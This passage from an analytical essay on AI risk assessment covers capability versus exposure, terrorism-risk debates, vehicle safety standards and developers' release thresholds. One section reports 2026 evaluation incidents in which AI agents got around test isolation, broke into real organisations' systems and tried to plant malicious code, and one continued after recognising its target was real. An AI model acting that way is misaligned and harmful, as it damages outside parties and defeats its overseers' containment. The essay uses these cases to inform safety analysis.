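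Brown and Cox were responding to a 2010 article in which Ezell and colleagues called expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". Ezell and colleagues held that every probability depends on what the analyst knows, and that terrorism does not fundamentally differ from natural hazards in this respect. In a later letter, Ezell added that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove the alternative methods would work for real terrorism analysis.

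Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts cannot take account of facts that only the attacker knows. They also pointed out that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

A counterexample shows that multiplying three separately estimated factors can lead analysts to choose the wrong defence. It does not show how often this happens, or that analysts could build a better model with the information they have. Ezell and colleagues' first indicator is reasonable when attackers can learn little before they act, as in Brown and Cox's own example of weak research. It is also useful for finding risks so small that no plausible correlation would matter, but it is a poor basis for dividing a defence budget when attackers can investigate their options and switch targets.

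The National Research Council reached a similar conclusion, drawing partly on Cox's work. Its committee accepted dividing risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence, but found that multiplying them was "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism because the factors influence one another. By contrast, it judged the department's models of floods, earthquakes and hurricanes to be near the state of the art.

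Many AI accidents are more like the flood example than like terrorism. Nobody is trying to cause them, but people still respond to the system and its safeguards. Misuse has the same problem as terrorism whenever attackers can test a model before using it, because they can try a prompt many times in private and wait to attack until it works.

### Four repairs

The simplest repair is to estimate exposure separately at each level of capability. The analyst multiplies the terms within each level, then averages the results. In this invented example, a developer does not know how capable its next model will be:

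| Chance of this level | Success rate | Attempts per year | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |
| 30% | 5% | 2,000 | 100 |
| 20% | 20% | 5,000 | 1,000 |

The expected number of successful attacks is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.2 × 1,000, or 235. Multiplying the average success rate of 6% by the average of 2,100 attempts would give only 126. The cyberattack study uses the first method, which still assumes that the terms are uncorrelated within each level. An analyst also can't use it to work out what happens when defenders respond to the attacks without making new estimates for that case.

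When exposure depends on what a developer knows and decides, scenarios that specify both capability and exposure are clearer. Pathway A has three: a weak model with open access (90 frauds), a strong model with restricted access (90), and a strong model with open access because the tests missed the danger (810). A reader can see the danger in the last scenario without knowing its probability. At the 12.5% probability assumed earlier, that scenario accounts for 56% of the expected frauds.

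A more demanding repair is to model the choice that links capability to exposure. Suppose an attempted fraud costs a criminal $500 in time and equipment, and a success brings in $10,000. An attempt brings in $400 on average at a 4% success rate, which is less than it costs, and $600 at 6%, which is more. If many criminals face similar costs, a small improvement in the AI model could greatly increase the number of attempts. A safeguard that brought the success rate back below 5% could stop most of them, but an analyst who assumed a fixed number of attempts would miss this benefit.

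Cox recommends two-level models for choosing a defence. The analyst works out the attacker's best response to each available defence, calculates the resulting harm, and selects the defence with the least harm. This requires evidence about the attacker's goals, costs and alternatives, and an estimate of what the attacker believes, since criminals who overrate an AI model may use it even when it doesn't help them. A model of ordinary adoption also needs to include prices and competing products as well as the AI's ability.

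If the analyst can't tell what attackers know, the remaining option is to report a set of possible probabilities and choose the defence that does best in its worst case. This can take the most work, because the analyst has to calculate the result of every defence under every set of probabilities. Brown and Cox derive three sets for their example, depending on what the attacker can investigate. With their assumptions, the expected deaths are:

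| What the attacker can investigate | Chance of attack on A and on B | All against A | All against B | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither attack | 0% and 100% | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| B only | 40% and 60% | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Both attacks | 30% and 42% | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |
| Worst case | | 612,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Splitting the defence has by far the best worst case, but it leads to 60,000 more expected deaths if the attacker turns out to be unable to investigate anything. The choice also depends on which cases the analyst includes. A far-fetched case could determine the decision, so the analyst should explain why each case is plausible.

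Without any defence, expected deaths would be 720,000 if the attacker could investigate both attacks, compared with 600,000 if the attacker could investigate neither. In the first case, there is a 28% chance that neither attack will work and none takes place, but any attack that does take place succeeds. Brown and Cox call this the lowest-risk case because of the chance that there is no attack.

### Signs that an estimate needs repair

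The easiest check, which requires no new data, is to pair the values of the two terms in the most and least harmful ways and see whether the decision changes. In pathway A, pairing high success rates with few attempts gives 90 frauds, and pairing them with many attempts gives 410. Pathway B's 160 lies between these figures, so the ranking depends on the correlation. If B caused 50 or 500 frauds, the ranking would be the same under both pairings and no repair would be necessary. Brown and Cox argue more generally that information from research has no value for a decision it cannot change, even if it improves the prediction.

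If the decision does change, records from before and after a specific event can show whether the terms are connected:

- After a better model launches, total use or the number of attempted attacks rises by more than the earlier trend would predict.
- After one target gets stronger defences, attacks on similar targets increase.
- A model's success rate in real attacks falls over time, while its score on a fixed test stays the same. This suggests that defenders have adapted.

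None of these signs is conclusive on its own. Fradkin warns that comparisons around a release assume that nothing else, such as a large app joining the marketplace, affected demand at the same time. Comparing several releases, or comparing products that changed with products that did not, reduces the risk of mistaking a coincidence for an effect of the release.

Past success rates can also hide a connection between who attacks and which attack they choose. Brown and Cox give this invented record:

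| Attackers | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 succeeded (50%) | 10 of 11 succeeded (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 succeeded (5%) | 100 of 1,000 succeeded (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 succeeded (46%) | 110 of 1,011 succeeded (11%) |

Attack B works nearly twice as often as attack A for elite attackers and twice as often for ordinary ones. In the combined record, however, A looks four times as likely to succeed as B, because elite attackers nearly always chose A. A defender who saw only the totals would strengthen the defences against A, and any attackers who switched to B as a result would succeed about twice as often as before.

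## When a general-purpose system has no separate exposure term

When capability and exposure move together, an analyst can estimate exposure at each level of capability and average the results, but only for a known pathway. People can use a general-purpose system for many tasks that its developer did not list in advance, so an analyst may be unable to say what they will use it for, or whom it could reach, without first knowing what it can do.

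### Road vehicles, where the split works

Carmakers assess faults in a car's electronics under ISO 26262, an international safety standard. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard bases its risk assessments on severity, exposure and controllability. Severity is how bad the injuries would be. Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. Controllability is the driver's ability to avoid the harm by reacting in time. It belongs to the capability term because it affects whether a fault leads to a harmful event.

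Suppose a steering fault is dangerous only on wet motorway bends, and driving records show that cars spend 2% of their time there. The 2% depends on roads, weather and drivers' habits, so it would be the same if the fault were ten times as common. The fault rate comes from tests of the steering system and does not depend on how often it rains.

Controllability assumes an attentive driver, so it does not apply directly to driverless vehicles. Shinde and colleagues propose extending it to cover how reliably the vehicle hands control to a backup system, such as one that pulls over onto the hard shoulder, and how well other road users can anticipate the vehicle's movements. Exposure is easier to apply to driverless vehicles because they have an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which their designers intend them to work properly, such as certain motorways in daylight.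 *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) cites two standards for specifying such a domain, ISO 34503 and the British PAS 1883.

A stated domain lets the maker adjust exposure to fit the evidence. Shinde and colleagues want separate test results for each part of the domain, because a backup that works on an open motorway may fail where something blocks the shoulder. If the backup performs worse in tests than it was designed to, the maker can test further or restrict the vehicle to the conditions where the backup works. The backup can also take over when the vehicle leaves its domain, so the limit does not depend on the main driving software.

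### What a stated use can restore

General-purpose models have no defined operating domain. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argued that most assessments of algorithms check a system's general properties without considering the conditions in which it will operate. Unless those conditions are specified, a general-purpose model has too many possible applications for its risk to be tractable to evaluate.

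In one of Khlaaf's examples, a self-driving car must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user at a legal speed to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Engineers can test this rule because the car has a specific domain, so they know what kinds of road user it will meet. A similar rule for a general chatbot would have to cover both a nurse checking a dose and a student writing an essay.

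Khlaaf proposes choosing one application, defining a domain for it and assessing the model there. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing, Relins and Birks (2026) doubt that this is enough. They want police forces to treat any tool built on a general-purpose model as general-purpose, however narrow its task appears, because the model's weaknesses carry over into the tool.

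Both positions are partly right because they concern different terms. Suppose a police force uses a model only to summarise witness statements. Specifying this use restores the exposure term, because the force can count the statements. The capability term is still hard to measure, because people may disagree about what a good summary is. A summary can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true.

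### New capability adds pathways

Suppose a system has a fixed list of pathways. Its expected harm is the sum, over the list, of the number of occasions E, the chance of a harmful event C and the average severity S. For a general-purpose system, the list itself depends on capability:

expected harm = Σ Eᵢ × Cᵢ × Sᵢ, for every pathway i in K(c).

Here c is the system's capability and K(c) is the set of pathways that a system with capability c opens. When c rises, the values in the sum change and the sum gains new terms.

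Suppose an office assistant has three known pathways to harm, with expected losses of $50,000, $30,000 and $20,000 a year. A new version fails half as often in all three, which cuts the total from $100,000 to $50,000. But it is also good enough to review contracts, and customers give it 20,000 of them in the first year. It misses a costly clause in 0.5% of them, and each miss costs $2,000 on average. This adds $200,000, so the true total is $250,000, five times the estimate based on the original three pathways.

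The analyst could not have found the missing pathway in usage records, because nobody gave contracts to the old version. Testing a range of correlations between capability and exposure would not have helped either, because changing the correlation does not add a pathway to the list.

Relins and Birks attribute the open list of uses to how little work it takes to add one. Building a narrow AI system takes labelled data, specialist engineers and a precisely defined task, so there are few enough systems for auditors to follow. With a general-purpose model, each new application takes only a new prompt. The model that drafts a police officer's emails can also summarise a witness statement or rank reports about children at risk. Officers often start such uses on their own initiative, so a list that the force's managers compile will probably be incomplete.

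Zanotti and colleagues call language models "multi-hazard systems" because their errors range from wrong diagnoses to bad stock market predictions. They add that models in use can show abilities that nobody foresaw during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, warns that AI systems are rapidly becoming more capable while evidence on their risks emerges slowly.

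Some of the gap is due to neglect. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, although safety standards call for considering foreseeable misuse. A more thorough search would find some of the missing pathways, but not uses that depend on abilities nobody has noticed yet.

### Deployment changes what the system can do

Customers can connect a model to tools, give it their own data or train it further. Each change produces a new configured system, whose capability term may differ from that of the system the developer tested.

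Suppose a developer sells access to a model that only writes text, and tests show an expected loss of $0.001 per run. A hundred customers each run it a million times a year, so the developer estimates a loss of $100,000. But some customers have added tools:

| What customers let the model do | Customers | Expected loss per run | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write text | 90 | $0.001 | $90,000 |
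| Send emails | 9 | $0.01 | $90,000 |
| Change and delete files | 1 | $0.50 | $500,000 |

The true total is $680,000, and a single customer accounts for 74% of it. The developer correctly counted the runs and measured the failure rate for the system it tested, but it wrongly applied that rate to systems that customers had changed. As the number of customers grows, so does the chance that one of them will build something far more dangerous than anything in the tests.

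Ziosi and colleagues say that methods for anticipating misuse are immature because what a model can do depends on prompts, tools and the systems around it. They also point out that when companies fine-tune a model for their own sector, the distinction between users and producers becomes unclear.

The problem is worse for the developer than for the customer. A customer knows which tools it has connected and can estimate the harm from its own system, but the developer may see only the number of runs. If the developer provides the tools, it can record which ones each run uses and estimate a separate rate for each set of tools. It can't do this for people who download the weights and modify the model on their own computers.

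Even the customer may misjudge the consequences of an output. Relins and Birks give the example of an AI summary of an incident report, which seems a minor convenience until a supervisor uses it to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety. The model is the same in both uses, but the second exposes the person whose safety is in question, who may never have heard of the model.

### Agents that reach people nobody exposed to them

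An AI agent can choose its own actions, so it may affect people who did not use it and whom its operator did not mean to affect. In three cases disclosed in July and August 2026, agents acted against real organisations during tests of their hacking skills.

The first involved OpenAI, which in July was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol in an environment designed to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got around the isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

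OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. Two of the three organisations had not noticed, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026).

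In the third case, AISI ran one hacking test 122 times with seven models in late July. *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* (Shivam, 2026) reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets in 10 of those runs. In the most serious incident, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected the code.

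| Test | How the agents reached the internet | Safeguards | Recorded extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They got around the isolation | OpenAI had disabled some of them | Hugging Face and OpenAI's own research systems |
| Anthropic | A configuration error left a connection open | The environments lacked standard safeguards | Three organisations, in 6 of 141,006 runs |
| AISI | AISI gave them access | AISI had switched off the filters against hacking | 19 unsanctioned actions, in 10 of 122 runs |

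Because none of these tests was a deployment, an assessor who counted planned users would have set exposure to zero and estimated zero expected harm, whatever the failure rate. That estimate would have been wrong for Hugging Face and the three organisations in Anthropic's disclosure.

Counting Anthropic's 141,006 test runs avoids an exposure count of zero, but it does not show who was at risk. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that one of the companies was affected because it had the same name as a fictional target in a test. No forecast of users or customers would have included that company.

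The rates are also hard to apply elsewhere. Six runs in 141,006 is about 4 in 100,000, but that rate probably includes many runs in which the agent had no connection to the internet. AISI's figure of 10 in 122, or 8%, comes from a test in which agents had internet access by design. It is also an average across seven models, although Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

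The test conditions made harm more likely than in ordinary use. AISI and OpenAI removed safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and OpenAI says that the guardrails in its products would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. AISI also said that its conditions differed from those of public release, according to the Chinese news report *英国AI安全机构披露：Anthropic与OpenAI模型在安全测试中失控* (吕, 2026). The cases are therefore good evidence that exposure can begin before release, but poor evidence of how often public products would do the same. AISI concluded that harm can come from agents that exceed their authority in internal research, as well as from people who misuse public models.

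Anthropic called its three incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because its prompts had told the models that they had no internet access. A correct configuration would probably have prevented all three. But how far the harm spread depended partly on the model. According to Hamit, one model stopped once it concluded that its target was real and unconnected to the exercise. Another, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was probably real and continued.

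In a simulated repeat of one incident, Anthropic found that two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, but still at concerning rates. The later models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

Greater capability can increase a system's reach even when planned exposure does not change. In an invented example, a developer runs 10,000 tests, and a configuration error leaves an internet connection open in 1 in 1,000 of them. A weak agent can't open a connection itself, and it acts against an outsider in 1% of the tests in which it finds one. The expected number of incidents is 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.01, or 0.1. A stronger agent gets around the isolation in another 2 in 1,000 tests, and it acts against an outsider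 in 10% of the tests in which it has a connection, so the expected number is 10,000 × 0.003 × 0.1, or 3. The expected number of incidents rises thirtyfold, although the number of tests is the same and the planned number of people exposed is still zero.

### Acting without a complete estimate

Zanotti and colleagues accept that nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose system, but they argue that regulators and developers can still use hazard, exposure and vulnerability to decide where to act. Although nobody can reduce a hazard before it has been specified, a regulator can restrict the use of language models in a worrying area, such as medical diagnosis. A developer can reduce exposure to unknown hazards by limiting the number of users at first. When a new system is introduced, they would also give priority to protecting vulnerable groups such as children and older people.

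They admit that limiting the number of users has a weakness, because some risks may emerge only in wide use. A small trial makes problems easier to detect and correct, but it resembles society less than a large one. They therefore want monitoring to continue after release.

Suppose a chatbot helps people write job applications. In a trial with 1,000 applicants, employers notice nothing. If ten million applicants use it, employers may stop reading cover letters, which would hurt people who never used the chatbot. The harm per user then depends on the number of users, so the trial could not have measured it. Here the capability term depends on exposure, which is the reverse of the problem with agents.

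Relins and Birks are more pessimistic about what anyone can learn from a trial. A study of facial recognition in one police force can inform its use in another, because the task is the same. With general-purpose models, they argue, findings from one use transfer poorly to the next, so each deployment needs its own evidence. They cite a 2025 study by Rein on programming, which should be one of the easiest tasks to check. It found that code written by AI models was often unfit for use even though it had passed automated tests. They recommend that police forces pause operational use of these models until researchers have developed and applied evaluation methods for specific policing tasks.

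The argument is convincing when the new use differs from the old one, but some findings transfer, as OpenAI's forecasts from past ChatGPT conversations showed. An assessor can reuse a measured rate if the kind of work people ask for, the tools, and the definition of failure are all the same. A trial with 10,000 office workers meets none of these conditions for a police force that wants to rank reports about children at risk.

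This weakens one part of Zanotti and colleagues' advice more than the rest. Restricting a use or limiting the number of users can reduce harm even if nobody can estimate the amount. But if the first users have no serious problems, that is evidence about the uses they tried and does not show that a developer can safely open the system to everyone.

### Three questions about separability

Two terms are separable when an assessor can estimate each without knowing the value of the other. The assessor can check this for a particular system by asking three questions.

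An assessor can state exposure before knowing the system's capability if they can name the exposure unit, the people within reach and the period, and can estimate the number of units from records or a forecast that does not use capability scores. Tests of new models make this urgent because testers have to decide whom an agent could reach before they have measured its ability. In a statement that appears in PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Anthropic said that safety testing comes before release because nobody yet knows what the model can do.

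**Would exposure stay the same if capability doubled?** The assessor first defines "doubled" concretely, for example as an agent that succeeds at twice as many of the relevant tasks or can work unaided for twice as long. The assessor then asks whether more people would use the agent, whether they would use it for something new, and whether it could reach anyone it cannot reach now. If the only change is more use in a known pathway, it is enough to estimate exposure at each level of capability. If the agent would have a new use or could reach a new group of people, the list of pathways is incomplete.

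**Does something outside the system enforce the limits on its reach?** An instruction to the model does not count, as Anthropic's incidents showed. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor that checks a vehicle's AI against explicit limits, and claims that this keeps the output within a safe range whatever happens inside the AI. A payment system that rejects large refunds works similarly. An external control can still fail, as OpenAI's isolation did, so the assessor needs evidence that the system cannot get around it. That evidence applies only to models no more capable than those used in testing.

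The answers differ from one system to another:

| System | Exposure stated before capability? | Same exposure if capability doubled? | Reach enforced from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless shuttle on one route | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a backup stops it when it leaves the route |
| Online shop's refund agent | Yes, from past conversations | Nearly, because customers write about their orders | Yes, if the payment system enforces the refund limit |
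| Public chatbot | Only for listed uses | No | Only for tools that the operator controls |
| Agent in a hacking test | Yes, in runs | Not if a better agent could get out | Only while the isolation holds |
| Model with downloadable weights | Only for listed uses | No | No |

The refund agent may use the same model as the public chatbot. The shop can answer yes to all three questions because it has chosen one task, given the agent few tools, and has a payment system that limits the damage. If the shop later lets the agent browse the web and write to suppliers, it has to ask the questions again.

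### What to report when an answer is no

An estimate without a separate exposure term can still be useful, but it covers less. The assessor can report estimates for individual pathways to harm, bounds on the system's reach, and an allowance for unlisted pathways.

Each pathway estimate should describe one configured system and one group of users, and the total should be labeled "listed pathways only". Capability and exposure may be separable in some pathways but not in others. For example, analysts can separately estimate how many conversations a public chatbot has about illness, even though nobody can list all its uses.

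A bound on reach gives the most harm the system could do within its limits, whatever its capability. If a shop's payment system rejects refunds above $200 and stops after 300 a day, an AI agent that issues refunds there can't pay out more than $60,000 a day. This bound covers only refunds, so if the agent can also send emails, the harm from those needs a separate bound.

The assessor should also account for the chance that the payment limit fails. Suppose an agent that got around the limit could cost the shop $50 million. A 1 in 10,000 chance of this each year adds $5,000 to the expected annual loss, while a 1 in 100 chance adds $500,000, more than four times the $120,000 the shop expects to lose on bad refunds. Tests can rarely distinguish such small chances. Even if testers make 300 independent attempts to get around the limit and all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is still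 1% per attempt.

The allowance for unlisted pathways is a judgement, but past incidents can inform it. Suppose a company lost $700,000 last year through pathways it had listed and $300,000 through unlisted ones. If the next year is similar, the company should add 43% to its estimate for the listed pathways. A rule that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's gives a second check. It estimates the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of incidents. If the company recorded 40 incidents and 4 of them were the only ones of their kind, the chance is about 10%.

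Both calculations assume that the future resembles the past. They will probably give too low a figure just after a model becomes more capable, gains new tools or reaches a new group of users. They are also a poor guide to severity, because one unforeseen incident could do more harm than all the earlier ones combined. Probabilistic risk assessment for AI has the same weakness. *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, a web page about the method, acknowledges that an assessment may miss unforeseen risks and may quickly become outdated as AI develops.

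The allowance should therefore have its own line and a wide range:

| Part of the estimate | Expected loss per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Eight listed pathways | $700,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |
| Failure of the limits on reach | $50,000 | $5,000 to $500,000 |
| Unlisted pathways | $300,000 | $50,000 to $5 million |

The assessor can divide the spread between capability and exposure only for the first row, and only if the two terms are separable in that row's pathways. Dividing the third row the same way would require estimating how many people an unknown use will reach and how often it will harm them. The third row also has by far the widest range in this example, so even perfect knowledge of the eight listed pathways would leave most of the uncertainty. Monitoring for new uses and limiting the system's reach more tightly would do more to reduce it.

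## Using the two terms to decide on release

A developer with a finished model has to decide who may use it and with what safeguards. Most developers base this decision on capability alone, requiring stronger safeguards once a model can do a specified dangerous thing. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that METR found such thresholds in 9 of 12 published safety policies. The alternative is to estimate the expected harm under each release condition and compare it with a limit, which requires both the capability and exposure terms.

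### Rules triggered by capability

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a Critical level for cybersecurity that does not depend on the number of customers. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems on its own, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance.

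The best argument for such a rule is that a developer can apply it before release, when it has no usage records and can only guess at misuse. The rule also covers testing, when planned exposure is zero. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from preliminary results that it could not rule out the Critical level for its Astra model. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, without waiting for a final classification. After more tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that the model had reached that level.

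A clear test is also hard to dispute. Anterola and colleagues propose stronger safeguards for any model that completes *The Last Ones*, AISI's simulated network attack, within 100 million tokens, which no model had done before 2026. They require the lower confidence bound on the completion rate to be above zero. This is meant to keep the result from depending on one lucky run, but a single completion always puts the bound above zero. A model with a true completion rate of 5% would trigger the rule in 40% of ten-run tests and 99% of hundred-run tests, so developers need to fix the number of runs in advance, as the paper recommends.

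Thresholds written in general terms are easier to dispute. Anthropic has said that it is hard to judge whether a model passes its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It also said that "many models already" give significant help if the higher threshold is read literally, and that it would probably revise the wording. OpenAI was rewriting its whole framework in August as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Some revision is reasonable because much of OpenAI's framework dates from 2023, but a company that sets its own thresholds can also change them just as they start to restrict it.

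### Rules based on expected harm

A release decision is meant to limit expected harm, which also measures a safeguard's benefit in the same unit as the damage. Suppose a filter prevents $500,000 of expected harm a year but blocks legitimate work worth $2 million. A capability rule might still require the filter, because the rule doesn't depend on either figure. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks is closer to an expected-harm rule, since it refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale".

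Under this approach, a developer who wants to launch can choose favourable values for inputs that nobody has measured. A capability rule leaves less room for this, which is a reason to use both. Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that each combines fixed requirements for unacceptable events with estimates of probability. For AI, a capability test could determine when a developer must add safeguards and produce a harm estimate, and that estimate could determine which release conditions are acceptable. Anterola and colleagues also intend their capability test to trigger closer scrutiny, and leave the release decision to a fuller assessment.

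### Harm under five release conditions

Anterola and colleagues estimate how much a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add to the harm from cybercrime. Like Murray and colleagues in their cyberattack models, they calculate each pathway's expected harm as attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success, and compare it with a baseline without AI. The baseline is an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, which they divide among ten pathways and five tiers of attacker, from unskilled criminals to nation-states. For stolen passwords, for example, they assume 80 million phishing attempts a year without AI and 20% more with it. They also assume that 12% of the added attempts succeed and that each success costs $10,000, so the added harm is $19.2 billion.

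That calculation counts only the added attempts. If AI also raised the success rate of the original 80 million attempts from 10% to 12%, the pathway would cause another $16 billion of harm.

Across the ten pathways, the added harm comes to $67.9 billion a year if the model is a public service. To estimate it for other release conditions, the researchers multiply by an exposure scalar, which is the harm under that condition relative to public access:

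| Release condition | Exposure scalar, from least to most skilled attackers | Added harm per year | Range across the baseline's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 for all | $135.8 billion | $27.2 to $271.6 billion |
| Public service | 1 for all | $67.9 billion | $13.6 to $135.8 billion |
| Public service with safety filters | 0.60 to 0.45 | $39.3 billion | $7.9 to $78.7 billion |
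| Vetted users | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion | $0.06 to $0.63 billion |
| Internal use | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

They compare these figures with $1 billion a year. The $1 billion comes from a California law, where it refers to damage from a single incident. Dividing it by $67.9 billion gives the highest acceptable scalar, about 1.5%. A developer that restricts access would therefore have to show that its identity checks, monitoring and other safeguards cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of the public level, a reduction an auditor could measure.

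The scalars are the researchers' own unsourced judgements, and the researchers advise against using the values for release decisions without independent validation. They are most confident that the harm from public access exceeds $1 billion. About 73% of the harm comes from the two least skilled tiers, where better defences could offset much of it, but $18.25 billion would remain even if defenders stopped all of those attacks.

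A bigger problem is that the estimate depends very little on capability. A model that never completed *The Last Ones* would still add $49.9 billion in estimated harm, because the calculation assumes the same harm from unskilled attackers whatever the model's ability. The $1 billion limit would therefore rule out public access to a model that does not trigger the paper's capability test. Using the limit requires separate evidence of how the harm from unskilled attackers varies with the model's ability.

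### One scalar for every model and pathway

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses one scalar per release condition in its main formula, whatever the pathway or the model's capability. The appendix varies the scalar by tier of attacker, though still not by capability, because unskilled criminals rarely pass an identity check, while a nation-state can pose as a legitimate customer. For vetted access, applying the lowest tier's scalar to every pathway would give $0.07 billion of added harm, and applying the highest tier's would give $6.1 billion, so the choice of scalar determines whether vetted access stays under the limit.

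The appendix still uses the same scalars at every level of capability. To test this, suppose a later model lets newcomers succeed at the most sophisticated attacks (the top two tiers) as often as today's attackers do, which in the paper's figures is 10% to 20% of the time instead of 1% or less. If all the other values stay the same, the added harm changes as follows:

| Release condition | Current model | Later model | Increase |
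|---|---|---|---|
| Public service | $67.9 billion | $71.3 billion | 5% |
| Vetted users | $0.32 billion | $0.49 billion | 56% |

The harm from vetted access rises much faster because identity checks tend to miss the attackers who gain most. A single scalar fitted to the current model would predict only $0.33 billion. The scalars would probably rise too, since a more capable model is more worth stealing. If the scalars for vetted access doubled, the harm would be $0.99 billion, almost at the limit.

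The paper's exposure scalar also includes part of the capability term. It combines attackers' access, the model's remaining ability under safeguards, the volume of use, the chance that monitoring misses an attack, and leakage such as stolen weights. Access, volume and leakage affect how many attempts occur, while remaining ability and monitoring failures affect how many succeed. An analyst who measures the success rate with safeguards running and then multiplies by this scalar counts the safeguards twice. It is safer to estimate attempts and the success rate separately for each release condition and level of capability.

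### Access decisions in September 2026

Two releases in September 2026 show how far access can vary when capability is similar. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the two products as the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1. According to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 & Mythos 5.1*, Mythos 5.1 is for organisations vetted through one of two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences.

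Finance.ua's *Anthropic представила Claude Fable 5.1 і Mythos 5.1* reports that Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in source code, but that Anthropic redirects some riskier requests, such as writing exploits, to its Opus models. A test of the underlying model without safeguards would give the same result for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, but the two products differ in both terms of a harm estimate, the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds. Suppose criminals make 100,000 attempts a year through the public product and 0.1% succeed, while they make 50 through the restricted product and 40% succeed. The public product leads to 100 successful attacks and the restricted one to 20, even though each attempt through the restricted product is 400 times as likely to succeed.

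Anthropic's published figures on its safeguards mostly measure inconvenience to users. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the June announcement of the previous versions, reported that the public model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported 85% fewer false alarms on harmless medical questions. A harm estimate instead needs the share of harmful requests that get past the safeguards.

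OpenAI released Astra as GPT-6 Astra with restricted cyber functions. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to launch Astra with tougher safeguards after rogue agent incident* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the stronger safeguards could sometimes interfere with legitimate uses. Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level, while the Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic still placed Mythos 5.1 in its lowest risk tier. The two scales are not directly comparable, but both companies limited access to their models' strongest cyber abilities, which a reader would not have predicted from the labels alone.

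Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists the criteria the European Commission uses to decide whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties for its developer. The criteria cover both capability, such as the computing power used in training, benchmark results and the model's level of autonomy, and reach, such as the number of registered end-users. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The annex does not combine the criteria into an estimate of harm, and the number of registered users is often a poor measure of exposure.

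### A limit of 10,000 events

For the invented system with a median of 1,000 harmful events a year, the failure rate is uncertain by a factor of 10. Its use has a median of 100 million conversations and is uncertain by a factor of 3. Suppose the company will allow a public release only if the chance of more than 10,000 events in the first year is below 5%.

If the two terms are independent, the logarithm of the number of events has a standard deviation of 1.30. The limit is ten times the median, which puts it ln 10 / 1.30 = 1.77 standard deviations above the median on the log scale. If the logarithm is normally distributed, the chance of exceeding the limit is 3.8%.

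| Case | Median events | Limit, in standard deviations above the median | Chance of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release, independent terms | 1,000 | 1.77 | 3.8% |
| Public release, correlation of 0.5 | 1,000 | 1.50 | 6.7% |
| Use capped at 10 million conversations | 100 | 3.92 | About 0.004% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the public release fails the company's test, even though neither term's range has changed. A release capped at 10 million conversations passes easily. Demand would almost certainly exceed the cap, so exposure becomes a known number and its correlation with the failure rate no longer matters.

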